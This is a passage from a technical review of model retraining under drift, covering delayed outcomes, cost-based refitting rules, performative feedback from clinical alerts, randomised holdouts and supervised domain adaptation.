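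Training and deployment add the last part of the gap. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, study a cautious procedure that tests every new model on live cases in two stages before adopting it. They measure the time from a change to full deployment in cases:

L ≈ max(L_D, τ + m) + (τ + n₁) + (τ + n₂)

L_D is the time needed to detect the change, τ is the outcome lag, and m is the number of new cases needed for training. n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases that pass while the first and second tests collect their samples. The lag appears three times because each test also has to wait for outcomes. With their settings, a lag of 800 cases makes up 2,400 of the cycle's 6,390 cases. In the shop, two such tests would add at least 60 days.

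If the next change comes before the retraining cycle ends, the new model is out of date before it is fully in use. On a stream of insect-sensor readings, documented changes were at least 25,497 cases apart, leaving plenty of time. On an electricity-price stream, a detector signalled a change about every 1,678 cases. The cautious procedure beat simple detector-triggered refitting on two of the three streams with enough time between changes, and on none of the four where changes came too soon. Seven streams are too few to establish a general rule, and one of the favourable results reversed with a different kind of model.

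### Detecting a change from late outcomes

A drift detector is meant to prevent unnecessary refits. ADWIN, a common choice, keeps a window of the model's recent errors and signals drift when the average errors in two parts of the window differ by more than expected by chance. It can't calculate an error until the outcome is known. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a bank confirms only after a dispute, and loan default, which may happen months after the lender's decision. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this delay as a blind period in which drift can go undetected.

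A delay in observing outcomes makes the detector's estimate late, and may also bias it if the delay depends on the outcome. Suppose a lender classes a loan as bad as soon as the borrower defaults, but as good only after full repayment. In the first months after a change, nearly all the new loans with a known outcome will be defaults, so refitting the model on them would greatly overstate the risk.

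Features arrive without delay, but they can change without making the model less accurate. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) considered a fraud dataset in which 190 of 428 features changed distribution in the later half. The model's performance did not consistently worsen, so he excluded the dataset from his main experiment. Monitoring errors also worked badly on this dataset, because only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, which made the error rate volatile. In 51 of 54 trial configurations, the drift detector ADWIN used all its allowed refits on false alarms before the change.

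### Weighing a refit against a stale model

Even a real change in the data may not justify retraining. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a firm that predicts house prices for customers interested only in mansions. If studio flat prices change but mansion prices don't, retraining will hardly improve the predictions these customers ask for.

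Their method, CARA, therefore measures errors near the cases the model has to predict. For one such case q, the cost is

ψ(q) = (1/n) Σ sim(q, x) × ℓ(M, x, y)

The sum covers the n latest cases with known outcomes. The similarity sim(q, x) is close to 1 for cases like q and close to 0 for very different ones, and ℓ is 1 when model M gets the case wrong. CARA calculates the staleness cost by adding up ψ for all current cases and subtracting the same sum calculated on M's training data. The subtraction removes errors that were there from the start, which a refit would probably not fix.

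The operator converts the computing time of a refit into the same units, for example by deciding that five seconds count as much as 150 wrong predictions. CARA chooses a threshold using the first part of the stream, then refits whenever the staleness cost exceeds it. Other versions use a cumulative cost or refit at a fixed interval that they choose.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared these rules with the best possible sequence of decisions, calculated in hindsight. The table shows each rule's extra cost over that sequence and its accuracy, both averaged over a range of refitting costs.

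| Dataset | CARA with a threshold | ADWIN | Never refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8%, 68% | 286%, 72% | 17%, 64% |
| Flight delays | 6%, 60% | 86%, 62% | 141%, 54% |
| Forest cover | 26%, 66% | 74%, 80% | 189%, 53% |

The paper's abstract claims that CARA is more accurate than drift detectors, but on these averages the drift detector ADWIN was more accurate on all three datasets. CARA's advantage on the electricity dataset came from refitting about twice, compared with 20 times for ADWIN. The total cost also favours CARA because it includes the staleness measure that CARA is designed to reduce.

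Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use a simpler cost. Over a series of periods, it is proportional to

α × (number of refits) + Σ (error rate of the model in use), with α = c / (eN)

Here c is the cost of a refit, e the cost of one mistake and N the number of predictions per period. If a refit costs $20,000, a mistake costs $10 and the model makes 10,000 predictions per period, α is 0.2. A refit that lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points then pays for itself after four periods.

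The operator doesn't know future error rates, so the method of Regol and colleagues estimates them with a regression on how a few earlier models performed as their data aged. It forecasts a range of total costs with and without a refit, and refits if the 95th percentile of total cost is lower with the refit. Over a range of α values, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on the other.

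On electricity prices with α = 0.1, the method refitted 2.5 times on average and had a total cost of 2.24, compared with 2.39 for the better ADWIN setting and 1.93 for the best schedule in hindsight. With α = 0.9, the method's total cost was 2.69 and CARA's was 2.78, but this difference may be noise. CARA and the best schedule in hindsight both had no refits, so they should have had the same total cost on the same data, yet the hindsight schedule's reported total was 2.68.

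Both papers count prediction errors, but a decision engine should be evaluated by its regret, so refitting the model helps only if it changes which actions the engine takes.

### Schedules and triggers across 3,933 runs

Dasari tested how simple refitting rules perform when refits are limited and take time. The experiment used synthetic data, records of network traffic with and without intrusions, and loans from the American company LendingClub. Each stream had a sudden, gradual or recurring change halfway through.

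The rules were:

- **Periodic:** refit at equal intervals.
- **Error threshold:** refit when the average error over recent cases exceeds a set level.
- **Drift detector:** refit when ADWIN signals a change.
- **No refits:** keep the original model.

Each refitting rule had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 refits. The delay between starting a refit and using the new model ranged from 3 to 2,050 cases, and no rule could start a refit while another was in progress. In half of the experiment, the model stayed frozen between refits, while in the other half it also updated after every case.

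With frozen models, the choice of rule mattered a great deal. The figures are accuracies after the change on the synthetic data.

| Rule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No refits | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Periodic refitting also had the highest average on the real datasets. For network traffic it reached 84%, compared with 76% for the error threshold and 71% for ADWIN. For loans it reached 70%, compared with 67% for the error threshold and 69% for ADWIN. The error threshold's lead under recurring change was not statistically significant.

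The error threshold did badly because it wasted its refit budget on noise. When refits were quick, it used all of them before the sudden change, an average of 11.7 across the three budgets. Longer delays blocked some of these early refits and left part of the budget for later, which raised accuracy under sudden change from 49% to 72%. ADWIN had the opposite problem under gradual change, using only 30% of its budget because two parts of its window rarely differed sharply enough to trigger a refit.

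Delay can also prevent a periodic schedule from using all its refits. With 20 refits over 10,000 cases, one is due every 500 cases. If each takes 520 cases, it is still running when the next is due, so every second refit is skipped and only about ten take place. Dasari found that long delays nevertheless reduced the accuracy of periodic refitting by less than one point under sudden or gradual change.

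A fixed budget especially disadvantages rules that refit too early. Sadeghian and colleagues instead penalized each refit and delayed outcomes by 800 cases. When a refit counted as much as one wrong prediction, a fixed schedule did best on seven of 13 streams and a drift detector on five, with a tie on the last. When it counted as much as 200, no rule ranked consistently above the others. At the lower penalty, dropping the two tests of each new model improved the net result on 11 streams, which suggests that delaying good models did more harm than stopping bad ones prevented.

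### Why incremental updates removed the differences

When Dasari let the model update after every case, all the refitting rules, including never refitting, had almost the same accuracy. It was about 77% on the synthetic data, 96% on network traffic and 70% to 72% on loans. None of 54 comparisons met the study's standard for a practical difference, which required an accuracy gap of more than 2 percentage points that was also large enough relative to its spread.

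The model was a logistic regression, and each update has a simple form:

w ← w + η(y − p)x

Here w is the list of coefficients, x the features, y the outcome, p the predicted probability and η a small step size. After a change, the errors y − p become large in a consistent direction, so each new case moves the coefficients towards the new relationship. A full refit uses the same kind of model and the same algorithm on recent cases. By the time the refitted model is ready, the model updated with each case has usually reached similar coefficients. Updating also kept the errors so steady that ADWIN triggered only about one refit per stream under sudden or gradual change.

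The comparison with refitting was unequal, however, because updates took effect at once and did not count towards the budget. A model could have thousands of updates but no more than 20 refits. On the loan data, a frozen model with periodic refits was 70.4% accurate, about the same as the updated model.

The assumption of immediate outcomes matters even more for decision engines. In the simulation, the lender learned right after each prediction whether the borrower would default. In the shop, updates could not begin until day 30, and collecting all 5,000 outcomes would still take 130 days. Updating removes the wait for the next refit, which accounts for at most 30 days of the delay on a monthly schedule.

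Dasari also lists the linear model as a limitation, since a neural network may adapt differently. Fujiwara and colleagues, whose models included neural networks, found that well-timed refits often beat incremental updates after sudden changes in time series. The changes in Dasari's streams were also partly artificial, because he injected drift even into the two real datasets, and he used only three versions of each. On network traffic, the model without refits or updates was right only 29% of the time after the change, so reversing all its answers would have made it right 71% of the time. Few commercial models are likely to face such a complete reversal. The work is a single-author preprint, and its result is best read as applying to linear models with immediate outcomes.

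### A grid merger and a flu forecast

Between keeping a model and refitting it, an operator can recalibrate it by using a few new outcomes to correct its predictions. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, compare the three options for analysts who use a model's predictions to estimate some other quantity, β. Their rule rates each option by

U = −E(MSE) − (λ/2) × σ²_risk − (θ/2) × σ²_ambiguity

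MSE is the mean squared error in β. The variances measure the uncertainty in that error that comes from random sampling (risk) and from not knowing how far the old model has decayed (ambiguity). The operator chooses λ and θ according to how much each kind of uncertainty matters. Refitting has no ambiguity term, so a larger θ penalizes only recalibration.

One test used electricity records from New South Wales. In 1997 the state's grid merged with neighbouring Victoria's, which changed both supply and demand. A neural network, trained before the merger, forecast demand every half hour, and regressing these forecasts on price gave the coefficient β. After the merger, β rose from 6 to 15, and the mean squared error of its estimate rose nearly fivefold, from 0.186 to 0.903.

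For a hypothetical data centre, Hoffman and colleagues set a budget of $4,800, with $4,000 for a refit and $120 for each new measurement of demand and price. The rule was not given the merger date, but it recommended recalibration before the merger and a refit afterwards. Results over the following month supported the refit.

| Option | Mean squared error in β after the merger |
|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 1.37 |
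| Recalibrate | 0.73 |
| Refit | 0.08 |

The rule assumes that a refitted model will be as accurate as the original was at first, so it leaves out the time needed to gather data. The original network learned from 11,150 half-hourly readings. Collecting as many after the merger would take 232 days, almost twice the 120 days of post-merger records available for the rule's decision.

The other test concerned Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-like illness in the United States from internet searches. Google launched it in 2008 with a model fitted to official figures from 2003 to 2008, and updated it only once, in 2009. During the 2012–2013 season its estimates were twice the true number of cases, and Google abandoned the project in 2015. An off-season epidemic in 2009, alarming news coverage and frequent changes to Google's search engine had changed how searches related to illness. Hoffman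 and colleagues describe this as a mixture of gradual and fast drift, which makes it a less clear case than the merger.

They applied their rule to the information available in 2008, 2009 and 2011 for the region that includes New York and New Jersey. In 2008 a refit was better only for an operator with no aversion to ambiguity. In 2009 refitting was better for half the range of preferences and recalibrating for the other half, and by 2011 refitting was better for almost the whole range. Google had not published its costs, so the researchers assumed that a refit would take 5% of the budget and that a week of official figures would cost twice as much as a week of search data. The analysis shows that such a rule could have given a warning in time, but not that it would have prevented the later errors.

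The official figures arrived with a short delay. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which Google's estimates did not consistently beat a simple projection from two-week-old official figures. When outcomes arrive that quickly, using the latest ones directly may work better than maintaining a complicated model.

### Why a fresh fit may not give the effect of an action

The refit after the merger gave a more accurate β, which the paper calls the price elasticity of demand. But β was positive before and after the merger. If it were the effect of price, raising the price would make people use more electricity. More likely, hot or cold weather raises demand, and high demand then raises the price. A data centre could use such a coefficient to describe how price and demand move together, but not to predict the effect of changing the price.

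The unrecorded browsing described in the background section can cause the same problem for a retailer whose records are all new. Suppose a discount now adds 3 points to every customer's chance of buying but costs the equivalent of 4 points. Half of the customers browse first. Without a discount, 40% of browsers and 10% of the others buy. Staff offer the discount to 80% of browsers and 20% of the others.

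| | Share who browsed | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| Received a discount | 80% | 0.8 × 43 + 0.2 × 13 = 37% |
| Did not | 20% | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16% |

A model fitted to these records predicts purchases correctly as long as staff keep behaving this way. But the 21-point difference is seven times the discount's true effect. An engine that treated the difference as the effect would offer the discount to everyone and lose 1 point on each offer. Refitting the model weekly would repeat the error, and data from more customers would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

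Monitoring prediction errors doesn't reveal the problem, since the predictions are right. It can also miss a change in the effect. Suppose 20% of price-sensitive customers buy without a discount and the shop offers one to a random tenth of them. If the discount's effect falls from 10 points to 3, the overall purchase rate in this group falls only from 21% to 20.3%. A drift detector would need a very large sample to detect this, even though the discount has gone from profitable to loss-making. A seasonal rise in everyone's purchases could trigger the detector without changing the effect.

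Choosing at random who gets the discount removes the confounding, so the shop in the first example makes 50 random offers a day. It can also track the discount's effect directly by comparing customers who received one of these offers with those who did not. The shop has to keep making some random offers even when the discount no longer seems profitable, or it won't notice if the effect recovers. Random assignment matters even more when the engine's actions change the outcomes it later learns from, as when an alert prevents the event it predicted.

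## Clinical alerts: decisions that change the data used for retraining

A hospital alert warns staff that a patient may deteriorate, so they can prevent it. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the record shows a high predicted risk followed by a good outcome, as if the model had been wrong. A model refitted on such records will underestimate the risk.

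This is performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it concerns. A prediction is self-defeating if people's response prevents the outcome, and self-fulfilling if their response brings it about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then give those pupils extra help. The prediction doesn't change the pupils' recorded features, only their outcomes. If θ stands for the model's parameters, then

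P(X, Y | θ) = P(X) × P(Y | X, θ)

The second factor is a mechanism shift caused by the model itself, so every new version can cause another.

### A refit that withdraws useful alerts

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the deteriorations, so the new data contain only 10. A model retrained on these data estimates the risk for similar patients at 10%. If the hospital issues alerts only above 20%, these patients no longer trigger one, and doctors don't treat them without an alert.

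| Model in use | Estimated risk | Alert | Deteriorations per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| First refit | 10% | No | 40 |
| Second refit | 40% | Yes | 10 |

The refits can also settle on a single estimate. If doctors treat a share of patients equal to twice the estimated risk, successive refits converge to an estimate of 25%. Doctors then treat half the patients. Of the treated patients, 10% deteriorate, compared with 40% of the untreated, so the overall rate is 25%, as predicted. The model is stable and accurate, but 15 more patients in every 100 deteriorate than if doctors had treated everyone. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, use a similar example to argue that stability isn't necessarily desirable.

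### Withholding treatment can confirm a bad prognosis

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical self-fulfilling prediction. ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is scarce and risky, so a hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The hospital's model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so none of them receive ECMO and more of them die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0% survival for this group.

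Unlike the alternating alerts, this error doesn't correct itself, because the hospital never observes what ECMO would do for these patients, even if the technology improves. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that such predictions hinder learning even when they don't change the outcome. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment might have died anyway, but the hospital can't tell from the record.

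*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This could slow the feedback, but it can't show what would have happened to untreated patients if they had been treated. The article also suggests using data from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Those patients may have looked stronger than the rest, so a comparison still has to account for why doctors chose to treat them.

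### Better accuracy after a harmful change

Monitoring a model's accuracy may not reveal the harm caused by using it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) consider a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

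The following figures, invented for illustration, assume equal numbers of both kinds of tumour. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat slow-growing tumours only | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

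The model's ranking improves because the policy widens the gap between the groups. A successful alert can narrow that gap and lower the AUC. If 40% of high-risk and 10% of low-risk patients deteriorate without treatment, and the groups are equally large, the AUC is 0.70. If treatment lowers the high-risk group's rate to 10% as well, the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than chance, and a hospital that judged the alert by its AUC would switch it off.

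Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. This depends on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and on whether the new policy favours patients with good or bad prognoses. Their proof covers a simple case with one yes/no feature and an unchanged mix of patients. In some of their simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects.

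They prove a related result about calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% deteriorate. If a model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then either no group's treatment changed or the change had no effect on outcomes, so the model has not improved any treatment decisions.

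It is also not enough to model how outcomes respond to the predictions that staff see. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found in simulations that the same model of this kind produced very different outcomes under different rules for using it.

### What hospitals have measured

Evaluations often don't measure an alert's effect on patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* classifies only two of 20 studies as evaluations after deployment, and one of those consisted of interviews with 16 clinicians. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports an average AUC of 94.2% in live use at two German hospitals, compared with 94.8% on past records. This doesn't establish whether patients benefited, because the models would also have stayed accurate if staff had ignored their predictions.

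Staff sometimes ignore alerts. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* cites a study in which nurses dismissed most alerts, and this caused the software to issue more alerts for the same patients. An analyst therefore can't assume that an alert led to treatment.

The effect of treatment is sometimes better known. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure, and doctors use a risk score called ASPRE to decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues cite a trial in which aspirin reduced the risk to about 63% of its untreated level. If a group of women has an untreated risk of 10% and all of them take aspirin, a refitted model would estimate their risk at 6.3%. That error is smaller than the one in the invented example, but it could still move women below the threshold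 for treatment.

### Treating deployment as a change of environment

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, treat switching on an alert as a move from one environment to another. Let X be the patient's features, Ŷ the prediction and Y the outcome. D = 0 means that doctors don't see the prediction, and D = 1 means that they do. The two causal graphs are:

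- D = 0: X → Y and X → Ŷ
- D = 1: X → Y and X → Ŷ → Y

Hidden common causes may also link X and Y. With θ again standing for the model's parameters, the framework defines three quantities:

- **Deployment effect:** E[Y | do(D = 1, θ)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)], the change in the average outcome from switching on the alert.
- **Retraining effect:** the change in the average outcome from replacing the current version with a new one.
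- **Baseline predictor:** E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], the patient's risk under usual care without the alert.

An alert meant to prevent deterioration should estimate the baseline predictor, but a naive refit estimates E[Y | X, do(D = 1, θ)]. Boeken and colleagues call the difference performative bias. In the example of 100 patients, this bias is 10% − 40% = −30 percentage points.

Features and outcomes recorded while the alert is on can't determine the baseline risk. A deterioration rate of 10% is consistent with an untreated risk of 40% and an effective treatment, but also with an untreated risk of 10% and a useless one. The hospital needs further variables, Z, such as the treatment given. Boeken and colleagues call X and Z together a domain pivot if, once they are known, the outcome doesn't depend on whether the alert is on or which version is in use. They prove that the baseline predictor can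 then be calculated if the hospital has:

- X, Z and Y from patients seen with the alert on
- X and Z, but not necessarily Y, from patients seen with it off
- overlap, so that every combination of X and Z that occurs with the alert off also occurs with it on

The formula is

E[Y | X, do(D = 0)] = E[ E[Y | X, Z, do(D = 1, θ)] | X, do(D = 0) ]

To apply it, Boeken and colleagues use repeated regression:

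1. Using records from when the alert was on, fit a model of the outcome given X and Z.
2. Use this model to fill in outcomes for the patients seen with the alert off.
3. Fit a second model that predicts the filled-in outcomes from X alone.

Suppose doctors treat 90% of a group with the alert on and would treat 20% without it. If 10% of treated and 40% of untreated patients deteriorate, a naive refit estimates the risk at 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. The corrected estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40%, or 34%. This is the risk under usual care, which is lower than the 40% untreated risk because doctors treat some patients even without the alert.

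The hospital can collect Z without switching off the alert by asking doctors which treatment they intend to give and recording the answer before revealing the prediction. To test a new alert before deployment, it can show the prediction to one doctor and record that doctor's choice, while a colleague who hasn't seen the prediction decides the actual treatment.

### Why the reasons matter

Recording only the treatment may not be enough. Suppose half of the flagged patients look ill and have a 70% risk of deteriorating without treatment, while the other half look well and have a 10% risk. The average risk without treatment is 40%. If doctors treat only the patients who look ill, a refit on the untreated patients estimates the risk at 10%, the same wrong estimate as the naive refit in the first example.

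Z must therefore include how ill the patient looked. Even then, overlap fails if doctors treat every patient who looks ill. Before deployment, the hospital can't check that it has recorded everything relevant, because it has no outcomes with the alert on.

Missing outcomes cause a related problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies hospital records in which a result, such as a raised level of the heart protein troponin, is available only if a clinician ordered the test. Boeken and colleagues extend their method to such cases, provided that X and Z also account for why only some patients were tested.

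The paper's only experiment is a simulation in which the alert triggers a treatment that always works. The method estimated that deploying the model would reduce the average rate of bad outcomes by 0.47, and that replacing it with a naively refitted version would raise the rate by 0.47. It also recovered the baseline predictor. The risk formula printed in the paper implies a reduction of only about 0.28, so the simulation probably used a steeper risk curve. The simulation satisfies the method's assumptions by construction, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with real medical records.

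### Correcting a performance measure

If the hospital already knows the treatment's effect, it can use it to correct measures of the alert's performance. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, first estimate how much the alert has changed the overall rate of bad outcomes:

CE(M) = CE(I | post) × P(post) − CE(I | pre) × P(pre)

CE(I | post) and CE(I | pre) are the treatment's average effects on the patients who received it after and before deployment, and P(post) and P(pre) are the shares of all patients who received it. The corrected proportion of alerts that were right is

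P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A)

where P(D | A) is the observed rate of bad outcomes among patients with an alert, and P(A) is the share of patients with one.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients trigger an alert. Nobody received the treatment before deployment, and now all 100 do. The treatment reduces their risk by 30 percentage points, so CE(M) is −0.30 × 0.1, or −0.03. If the observed rate among alerted patients is 10%, the corrected proportion is 0.10 + 0.03/0.1, or 40%, as in the original data.

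In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, a 16-point rise in the treatment rate made the observed proportion of correct alerts about 65% too low in relative terms, although the model had not changed. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values. The method assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts and that the estimate of the treatment's effect is free of confounding. Adding treatment as a feature of the prediction model can make the problem worse because doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may learn that treatment indicates a higher risk.

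### Keeping a randomised holdout

In a holdout, the hospital randomly selects some patients, withholds their risk scores from their doctors, and refits the model only on those patients. This avoids having to reconstruct what doctors would have done without the score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues stress in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) that these patients can still receive every treatment. The hospital can also measure the effect of the alert by comparing holdout patients' outcomes with other patients'.

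A larger holdout produces a more accurate model but leaves more people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for N patients, n of them in the holdout, as

cost(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score fitted to n patients. Enlarging the holdout reduces k₂ quickly at first, but the improvement slows and eventually no longer justifies withholding scores from more patients. If the model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best holdout size grows with the square root of N, so a service with four times as many patients needs a holdout only twice as large.

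They applied this to a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years. The best holdout was about 10,300 women, or 2.6%, and the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was about 8,200. The paper gives two figures for the pre-eclampsia rate without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%, which imply that the holdout would cause roughly 17 to 32 extra cases. These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers had to use synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size, and the printed calculation leaves treated women with 37% of their original risk instead of 63%.

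The scores must also not affect the care of patients in the holdout. Doctors who learn from the scores which kinds of patients are at risk may apply that knowledge to patients without a score. Randomising whole hospitals or teams reduces this problem but makes care differ between places. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers may not resemble other patients.

### Exploring with known probabilities

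Instead of a holdout with the same chance for everyone, a hospital can withhold alerts with probabilities that depend on the patient. If the software records these probabilities, an analyst can estimate the average outcome under action a as

V(a) = (1/n) Σ 1[Aᵢ = a] × Yᵢ / P(Aᵢ = a | Xᵢ)

The indicator 1[Aᵢ = a] is 1 if patient i received action a and 0 otherwise. Inverse-probability weighting divides by the probability of the action, so each patient who received a also represents similar patients who received something else.

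Suppose the model flags 500 sicker and 500 less sick patients. Without an alert, 60% of the sicker patients and 20% of the less sick would deteriorate, or 40% overall. The hospital withholds the alert from 10% of the sicker patients and 50% of the less sick. Among those without an alert, 30 of the 50 sicker patients and 50 of the 250 less sick patients deteriorate. The raw rate is 80/300, or 27%. The weighted estimate is (30/0.1 + 50/0.5)/1,000, or the correct 40%.

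The estimate becomes unstable when an action is rare. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical flagged patients, each with a 40% risk without an alert and a 10% risk with one.

| Chance of withholding the alert | Patients without an alert | Weight of each | Standard error of the estimated risk | Extra deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 2.5 points | 150 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 6.2 points | 30 |
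| 1% | 10 | 100 | 20 points | 3 |

In the last row, one more deterioration among the ten patients without an alert raises the estimate by 10 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n reduces the standard error, but only to about 15 points. Capping the weights also reduces the noise but introduces bias. If the chance is zero, no weighting can help. Repeated regression avoids large weights by modelling the outcome, but for a rare action the model then relies on very few cases.

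### The cost of exploring

The main ethical objection to withholding alerts at random is the extra deteriorations in the table. Ansari and colleagues argue that doing so may put patients at risk once an alert has become part of standard care. Informed consent doesn't remove this objection because, as Chislett and colleagues note, it wouldn't justify exposing volunteers to serious harm. Requiring consent would probably also make the sample less representative.

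Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a hospital without a holdout still causes harm, spread across all its patients through inaccurate scores. In the table's example, withholding 10% of the alerts leads to 30 extra deteriorations, whereas a naive refit that withdraws all the alerts leads to 300. But the hospital could also keep its old model. Without drift, that model would remain accurate and the holdout would harm patients with no benefit. The case for a holdout therefore depends on how quickly risks change and how much harm an outdated score would cause.

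Whether a holdout is acceptable also depends on the illness. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest tooth decay as a condition where going without a score does little harm, and accept that a holdout is impossible where every patient must have a score. A hospital could randomly withhold alerts only for borderline patients, for whom doctors are unsure whether the alert helps, but it would then learn nothing about those at highest risk.

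Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing an alert by randomly choosing which caregivers have access to it. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, whose official definition changed in 2016, so a trial running at the time would have had to change the outcome it measured.

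## A new patient population: adapting from a few labelled cases

A hospital that starts treating a new population can't wait years for a trial, but it may have a few dozen patients with confirmed diagnoses within weeks. Supervised domain adaptation combines these cases with a large source dataset, and should do better than a model fitted to either alone. Kostin and colleagues work out when causal knowledge makes this possible and how many labels it takes. Their theory covers linear regression, and they illustrate it with an invented skin-cancer example.

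### Two causes and two symptoms

A model predicts skin cancer from two causes, genetic predisposition and sun exposure, and from two symptoms. The new patients have a different skin tone, which alters the first symptom. The second symptom's relationship to cancer may also have changed. The causes produce cancer in the same way in both populations, so they are safe features. Adding the second symptom improves the model if its relationship to cancer is unchanged, but may make the model worse otherwise.

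In the linear version, Y is a continuous quantity, such as the severity of the disease:

- causes: X₁ = U₁ + μ₁ and X₂ = U₂ + μ₂
- outcome: Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
- symptoms: X₃ = Y + U₃ + μ₃ and X₄ = Y + U₄ + μ₄

The noise terms U are independent, each with variance 1. In the target, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift up by t, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same.

In the source data, X₁ + X₂, X₃ and X₄ each estimate Y with an error variance of 1. A model that uses all the features averages these three estimates, which reduces the error variance to 1/3. In the target, the shift in X₃ moves this average by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the mean squared error.

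| Features in the source model | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Causes and second symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model with all the features is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the model with only the causes until about 2.4. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features likewise did better only after a strong shift. The hospital doesn't know t, so it can't tell from this table which model to use.

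### A list of candidate models

Incomplete causal knowledge still narrows the choice. Kostin and colleagues turn it into a list of feature sets, each of which might be the best invariant one:

- If the hospital knows the causal graph and which mechanisms have shifted, the list has one entry, the causes and the second symptom.
- If it is unsure about the second symptom, there are two entries, with and without that symptom.
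- If it knows nothing, all 16 subsets of the four features are on the list.

Data from several sources can shorten the list. Suppose two source hospitals differ only in their patients' average genetic predisposition. Every feature set without that variable fails an invariance test, which leaves eight sets. Invariant causal prediction would return only genetic predisposition, the one feature common to all eight. A model based on it alone has a squared error of 2 + t² in the target. The eight sets still include the one made up of the causes and the second symptom.

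Even when the analyst knows which features can shift, the list of candidate feature sets can be long. In one construction, every feature except one causes the outcome, and the analyst knows that only the remaining feature can shift. A list certain to contain the best feature set for every possible target still needs at least 2^(d−1) + 1 entries for d features, or 513 for ten.

The hospital fits one model to the source data for each entry. It also includes the model with all the features, in case the shift is small.

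### Choosing among the candidates

Let M be the number of candidates and n the number of target labels. A model's excess risk ε is its mean squared error in the target minus that of the best possible linear model there. The obvious procedure is to choose the candidate with the lowest error on the n labelled patients, but with many candidates, a poor one may come first by luck. If ε* is the excess risk of the best candidate, this procedure guarantees only

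ε ≤ ε* + C√(log M / n)

Aggregation methods use a weighted average of the candidates instead of picking one, and the best of these methods guarantee ε ≤ ε* + C log M / n. With M = 512 candidates and n = 100 labels, and ignoring constants, the extra term is 0.06 for aggregation and 0.25 for picking a single candidate.

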